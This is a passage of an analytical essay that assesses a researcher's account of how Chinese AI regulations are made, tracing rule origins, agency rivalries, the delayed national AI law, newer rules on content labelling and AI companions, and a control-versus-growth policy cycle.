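Sheehan later described a similar case to Differentiated Understanding. A taxi company in Wuhan published an open letter against ride-hailing platforms and self-driving cars, and a few days later one of Baidu's robotaxis hit a pedestrian. The minor incident set off an online debate about jobs, which two Chinese policy specialists told Sheehan had influenced the government's thinking on AI and employment. Their accounts support the idea that officials respond to public anger, although Sheehan does not trace a specific rule to the incident.

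### Tencent and "deep synthesis"

Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat and large games and video businesses, hoped to use AI-generated media widely. By early 2020 officials were planning to regulate deepfakes, and strict rules could have damaged this new market. That May the company's think tank, Tencent Research Institute, published a report calling it "amateur and unscientific" to label all AI-generated media "deepfakes". The institute proposed the term "deep synthesis" instead. It acknowledged dangers such as fraud and election interference, but urged governments not to rush into regulation.

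Sheehan found no use of "deep synthesis" in Chinese state media before Tencent's report. The Central Committee still wrote of deepfakes in December 2020, but by January 2022 the CAC was using "deep synthesis" in its draft. The term probably came from Tencent, directly or indirectly, but how it reached the drafters is unclear. Tencent's lobbyists may have promoted it, or officials may have picked it up after it became common among policy specialists.

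The new term may have worked against Tencent by broadening the rules. To show how useful the technology could be, Tencent's report discussed many kinds of generated media besides face swaps, and the CAC's rules then covered a similarly wide range, including text. Sheehan suggests that Tencent may have helped bring about rules that were milder but broader, though he allows that regulators may have intended to cover all these uses anyway. The evidence is timing and similar wording, with no testimony from drafters, so it supports Tencent's influence on the name much better than its influence on the scope.

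### The fight over the generative AI draft

The April 2023 draft drew what Singer and Sheehan call "unprecedented pushback". In their Carnegie Endowment paper, they write that scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes, while companies lobbied quietly for similar ones. They single out Baidu, which had released a limited version of its chatbot, Ernie Bot, a month before the draft. Public comment closed on 10 May, and many of the scholars' suggestions appeared in the final Interim Measures.

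The evidence for the scholars' role is fairly good, because much of their argument was public. Sun and Zeng, in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, also used public statements by legal experts and industry participants to judge what those groups' formal comments were likely to contain. The evidence for Baidu's role is thinner. For the lobbying, Singer and Sheehan cite a March 2023 news article about Ernie Bot's launch. The article appeared before the CAC published the draft, so it can support what they say about the chatbot but not a claim about lobbying over the draft.

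Even the scholars' success has another possible explanation. Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the softer text to economic policy and bargaining between agencies. A crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022 had cut their market value by more than $1 trillion, youth unemployment passed 20 percent in June 2023, and leaders urgently needed to restore business confidence. In this account, the Interim Measures were a compromise between the CAC and other authorities, and they signalled to investors that the officials who favoured AI development now had more influence.

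Both accounts quote Zhang Linghan's July 2023 statement that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security. Singer and Sheehan note that party circles often used this phrase. This makes it hard to tell whether scholars changed officials' minds or gave them good arguments for something they already wanted to do.

### The case for giving leaders more weight

Angela Zhang's article cites Sheehan's work respectfully and does not criticize the funnel, but it places much more weight on top leaders. Chinese officials depend on their superiors for evaluation and promotion, so agencies watch closely for changes in what the leadership wants. If this is right, it matters less that Xi does not write AI rules himself, because CAC officials already try to write rules he would approve. Officials can also consult many experts and then choose the advice that fits what the leadership wants.

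Zhang's book *High Wire* offers another model of Chinese technology regulation, the "dynamic pyramid". Zhang discussed it with Hendrix (2024) in the podcast episode *How China Regulates Tech*, whose introduction describes the model as focusing on the main players and their incentives. The funnel is weak on incentives. It identifies the participants but explains less about why officials accept one proposal and reject another.

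Pressure from the top can explain how strict a rule is without explaining what it contains. A weak economy gave the CAC a reason to soften its generative AI draft, but it doesn't explain which clauses the CAC rewrote. A general wish for control or growth also doesn't explain why a regulation on recommendation algorithms covers couriers' rest breaks. Sheehan's second layer leaves room for leaders to set limits and priorities, but he goes too far when he writes in the 2024 follow-up that top leaders "have not been the key players" in shaping the rules. They may not have chosen the provisions, but their priorities probably had a large effect on which ones survived.

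Other researchers also reject a purely top-down account. Xuechen Chen, a political scientist at Northeastern University's London campus, and co-authors argue in a peer-reviewed paper that commercial interests and traditional values have also influenced China's AI controls (described in Northeastern University, 2026). This supports Sheehan's general view that many participants shape regulation, but it does not test the funnel.

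Reverse engineering tends to miss proposals that regulators dropped. In one of Angela Zhang's examples, the first draft of China's E-Commerce Law had eight detailed provisions on data protection, most of which disappeared after technology companies lobbied against them. Someone who started from the finished law could miss the lobbying altogether. The method can therefore make scholars and journalists look more powerful than they are. A fairer test of their influence would collect the proposals made in a given year and track what happened to each.

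The method also explains the text of a rule better than its effects. Regulators turned the algorithm registry into something close to a licensing system in 2023 without rewriting the provisions that created it, so nobody could have found that change by tracing clauses. Angela Zhang's account is more helpful here because it emphasises how much discretion agencies have in enforcement and how closely they follow the leadership's priorities in using it. Article 20 had some effect on companies. An engineering manager at a delivery platform told Sheehan in July 2022 that changing the delivery algorithm had been a top priority. But Sheehan did not measure whether riders' lives improved, and the anecdotal evidence he cites suggests their work was still gruelling and insecure.

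## How the predictions held up and who has used the report

### The national AI law

Sheehan's most specific prediction concerned the national AI law. In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would start preparing a draft for the legislature. Sheehan wrote that a draft could appear in late 2023 or 2024, followed by six to eighteen months of revision. He noted that there were no firm deadlines, but on that schedule China would have finished the law by mid-2026 at the latest. That date passed without a law and apparently without a published official draft.

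At first the forecast looked reasonable. By August 2023, six specialists were analysing an expert proposal for the law in DigiChina's *Forum* (2023). The State Council planned to submit a draft in 2024 to the National People's Congress (NPC) Standing Committee, which passes most laws, according to *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) by the law firm Akin. The government kept its draft private, but legal institutes and universities published their own. Their *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 2.0*, from April 2024, would have required licences only for activities on a "negative list" and let companies register the rest.

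The official plans then became vaguer. In 2025 the State Council said only that it would "promote the legislative work for AI development", as the *South China Morning Post* journalist Phoebe Zhang reported in *What do China's plans for 'comprehensive' new AI law mean*. Singer and Sheehan connect the delay to China's wider push for growth after ChatGPT, when it chose to adjust its existing rules step by step.

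Later in 2025, before writing a separate AI law, the legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law to add provisions on AI. Sheehan had used that statute as his model for how an AI law would come about. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) that the provisions gave a solid legal basis for making the technology trustworthy, reliable and controllable.

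Official statements in 2026 were more ambitious but differed on how soon a law would come. In *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee*, published in March, the committee's chairman, Zhao (2026), named about thirty laws to write or revise that year but promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI. In a plan published on 11 May, the State Council promised to accelerate "comprehensive" AI legislation. In its own plan, published the same day, the Standing Committee asked the relevant bodies to carry out research and drafting, and said it would schedule a review if circumstances allowed. Phoebe Zhang described the State Council's new wording as the first confirmation that China was drawing up a comprehensive law, although the project was already three years old.

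The NDRC, China's economic planning commission, then began to support the law publicly. On 31 July its spokesman said it would speed up the legislative process, according to Securities Times's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). On 3 November another NDRC official described work on both a basic, comprehensive law and separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported these remarks the next day, noted that China still had no unified national AI law.

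The Standing Committee ended its next session on 6 November. According to People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), the committee ratified an agreement to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and passed several laws on other subjects. No official draft of the AI law appears to have come out by early December.

One of the laws passed that day, against cross-border corruption, had its first reading on 25 August, less than eleven weeks earlier, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The Standing Committee can therefore move fast once it has a draft, though an AI law would cover much more and would probably take longer. Sheehan's estimate of six to eighteen months for revision may still prove right, but he expected a draft too soon. The public record doesn't show whether ministries failed to agree on one or leaders preferred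 to wait.

Sheehan's account of how China would arrive at a law has held up better. Zhi told Legal Daily that China was making rules for separate fields first and would write a unified law when conditions were ripe. Zhi also suggested moving algorithm filing and security assessments from ministry regulations into statute, which is close to the law Sheehan had in mind.

The delay is also short compared with Sheehan's own precedent. Internet regulation took from the 2000s until 2017 to produce the Cybersecurity Law, whereas only five years have passed since the first algorithm rules. He was wrong to expect AI regulation to follow the same path much faster. But a prediction that a law will eventually arrive is almost impossible to refute, so the comparison with the Cybersecurity Law remains untested.

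### More rules for particular uses

Sheehan also expected China to keep issuing targeted regulations while it prepared the law, and it did. In March 2025, regulators adopted measures on labelling AI-generated content, and these took effect that September. Providers must add visible notices and embed identifying metadata in files. The deep synthesis rules already required two layers of labelling, so the new measures are a good example of the iterative approach Sheehan described.

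The rules on human-like AI companions covered a newer subject. The CAC published a draft on 27 December 2025, and Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports that it caused heated discussion among Chinese AI specialists. The final version came out on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July. It covers services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to offer continuing emotional interaction. According to 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), it excludes customer service bots, work assistants and study tools that do not offer such interaction.

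Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative. They also may not flatter users so much that it damages their real relationships, or manipulate them emotionally into unreasonable decisions. If a user seems to be growing dependent, the provider must display a reminder, such as a pop-up, that the content comes from an AI. Services with at least one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users must send a security assessment to the CAC's provincial office, according to *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规* (张 and 蔡, 2026).

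These rules fit Sheehan's account well. They target one kind of product and, as he expected of later rules, reuse algorithm filing and security assessments. They also address emotional dependence on chatbots, which is not mainly a problem of information control, and this supports his view that officials care about social harms. But information control is still prominent. The list of banned activities in Economic Information Daily's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026) begins with content that endangers national security or incites people to overthrow the socialist system.

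One newer set of rules is broader. On 20 March 2026, several regulators issued measures on ethical review, which the law firm Latham & Watkins summarises. Organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees and review that work, and some high-risk projects that affect behaviour, emotions or health also need a review by outside experts. These duties depend on the risk and apply across products, so they are closer to horizontal regulation than the rules Sheehan studied, and China introduced them without waiting for its national AI law.

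### Who leads on AI

Sheehan doubted that the CAC could keep its leading role once regulation moved from online content to areas such as self-driving cars, financial technology and frontier AI research. So far it has kept that role for AI services for the public, which are close to its original work, and it led both the Interim Measures and the companion rules. In July 2026 it published a draft law on cyberbullying that covers abuse carried out with AI, according to AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026).

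China is putting its national rules for self-driving cars in a traffic law, outside the series of regulations that the CAC has led. In August 2026 the NPC Standing Committee reviewed a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that has a separate chapter on autonomous vehicles. The State Council had put the revision on its legislative agenda for the year, as MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reported. The use of a traffic law supports Sheehan's doubts, although the CAC may have advised on the text.

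Sheehan was less successful at predicting which agencies would gain influence. He expected MIIT to take on a larger role as AI spread through industry, and thought MOST might recover some of its earlier importance. He did not mention the NDRC, which became the CAC's main rival. The NDRC signed the Interim Measures second, ahead of five other bodies. Singer and Sheehan treat this as a sign of rank, because the order of signatures helps determine budgets and careers. They add that the NDRC promoted a system for checking how new regulations would affect the economy, and business confidence in particular.

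The order of signatures is limited evidence of the NDRC's growing influence, because official lists of Chinese ministries usually place it near the top, so it would tend to sign early whatever its role. The fact that it signed at all is stronger evidence, since it had signed neither of the first two regulations. It also signed the companion rules, and its officials have been announcing progress on the AI law. These facts make a good case that its influence has grown, but they don't show that it has replaced the CAC.

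Sheehan expected MOST to play a larger role for two reasons. A new party commission on science and technology would reportedly have its office there, and the generative AI draft covered how companies train models, which is closer to MOST's work on research. MOST did sign the Interim Measures, after signing neither of the two earlier regulations. But it did not sign the companion rules, and Singer and Sheehan name only the CAC and the NDRC as key agencies from late 2022 to early 2025. The prediction came true for one regulation, but there is little sign that MOST has regained lasting influence. MIIT has continued to sign the main rules, but that alone does not show that its role has grown.

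### Control and growth

In their 2025 paper, Singer and Sheehan trace a policy cycle through four periods since 2017, in which control tightens when technology and the economy both look strong. This cycle helps explain why policy changed direction after the 2023 report.

| Period | Perceived position in AI | Economy | Policy | Key agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go Era", 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment and little regulation | MOST |
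| "Crackdown Era", 2020 to late 2022 | Largely caught up | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | Recommendation algorithm and deep synthesis rules, penalties for large technology companies | CAC |
| "Catch-Up Era", late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer generative AI rules, delay of the national AI law | CAC and NDRC |
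| "Crossroads Era", from early 2025 | At the frontier after DeepSeek-R1 | Weak, with venture funding for AI start-ups down almost 50% in early 2025 | New labelling rules and a campaign to spread AI through the economy | Undecided |

The last period began with the release of DeepSeek-R1, which came from a small Chinese company and performed about as well as the best American models of the time. It restored leaders' confidence while the economy was still weak, so the two pressures conflicted.

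This account helps explain the failed forecast about the AI law. Interest in a national law grew during the confident years, and Sheehan expected it to continue, but leaders were starting to worry more about economic growth. The periods are less distinct than the table implies, however. The State Council announced the AI law in June 2023, about half a year into the Catch-Up Era, so at least part of the government was still planning more regulation after the supposed turn.

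The first period, from 2017 to early 2020, raises a more basic problem. Singer and Sheehan write that technological confidence and economic growth moved in opposite directions for the first time in 2025. But by their own account, the economy was growing steadily in the first period while leaders still saw China as catching up in AI. Policy was permissive then, which suggests that confidence in the technology may matter more than growth. If so, their theory would predict tighter control after DeepSeek's success.

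The evidence since then is mixed. Officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, reportedly began screening the company's potential investors, and some of its employees reportedly handed over their passports. But the companion rules encourage companies to build services for children and older people while restricting what those services can do, and officials describe the planned national law as legislation for AI's "healthy development". Leaders seem to want both control and growth, and the theory does not predict which they will put first when the two conflict.

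Singer and Sheehan also offer a reason for the looser rules on chatbots that has little to do with the economy. A chatbot answers one person at a time, while a social media post can reach millions, so a few politically unacceptable answers threaten the party much less than a viral post. If officials came to see chatbots this way, they could have relaxed the rules even in a strong economy.

The 2025 paper supplements the policy funnel. The funnel already includes economic conditions and the leadership's priorities but explains little about how they change. The cycle describes those changes and helps explain when rules become stricter or looser. It cannot explain why a particular rule protects delivery riders or bans virtual partners for children. The funnel is still useful for that because it includes the roles of scholars, journalists and ministries. Singer and Sheehan use both kinds of explanation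 for the Interim Measures.

### Who has used the report

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety and governance, has used the report as course material. The journal *Horizons* published an essay Sheehan adapted from it, and he discussed his work in an interview with The Wire China.

Angela Huyue Zhang's 2024 academic article cites Sheehan's research. Citations of the 2024 follow-up are separate from those of the 2023 report. For example, the 2025 paper cites the follow-up for the history of the party's early worries about recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Sheehan co-wrote that paper, so the citation shows how his own research developed but is little evidence of its influence on others.

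These examples show that specialists and students have used Sheehan's work. They do not show that the report changed any government's policy.
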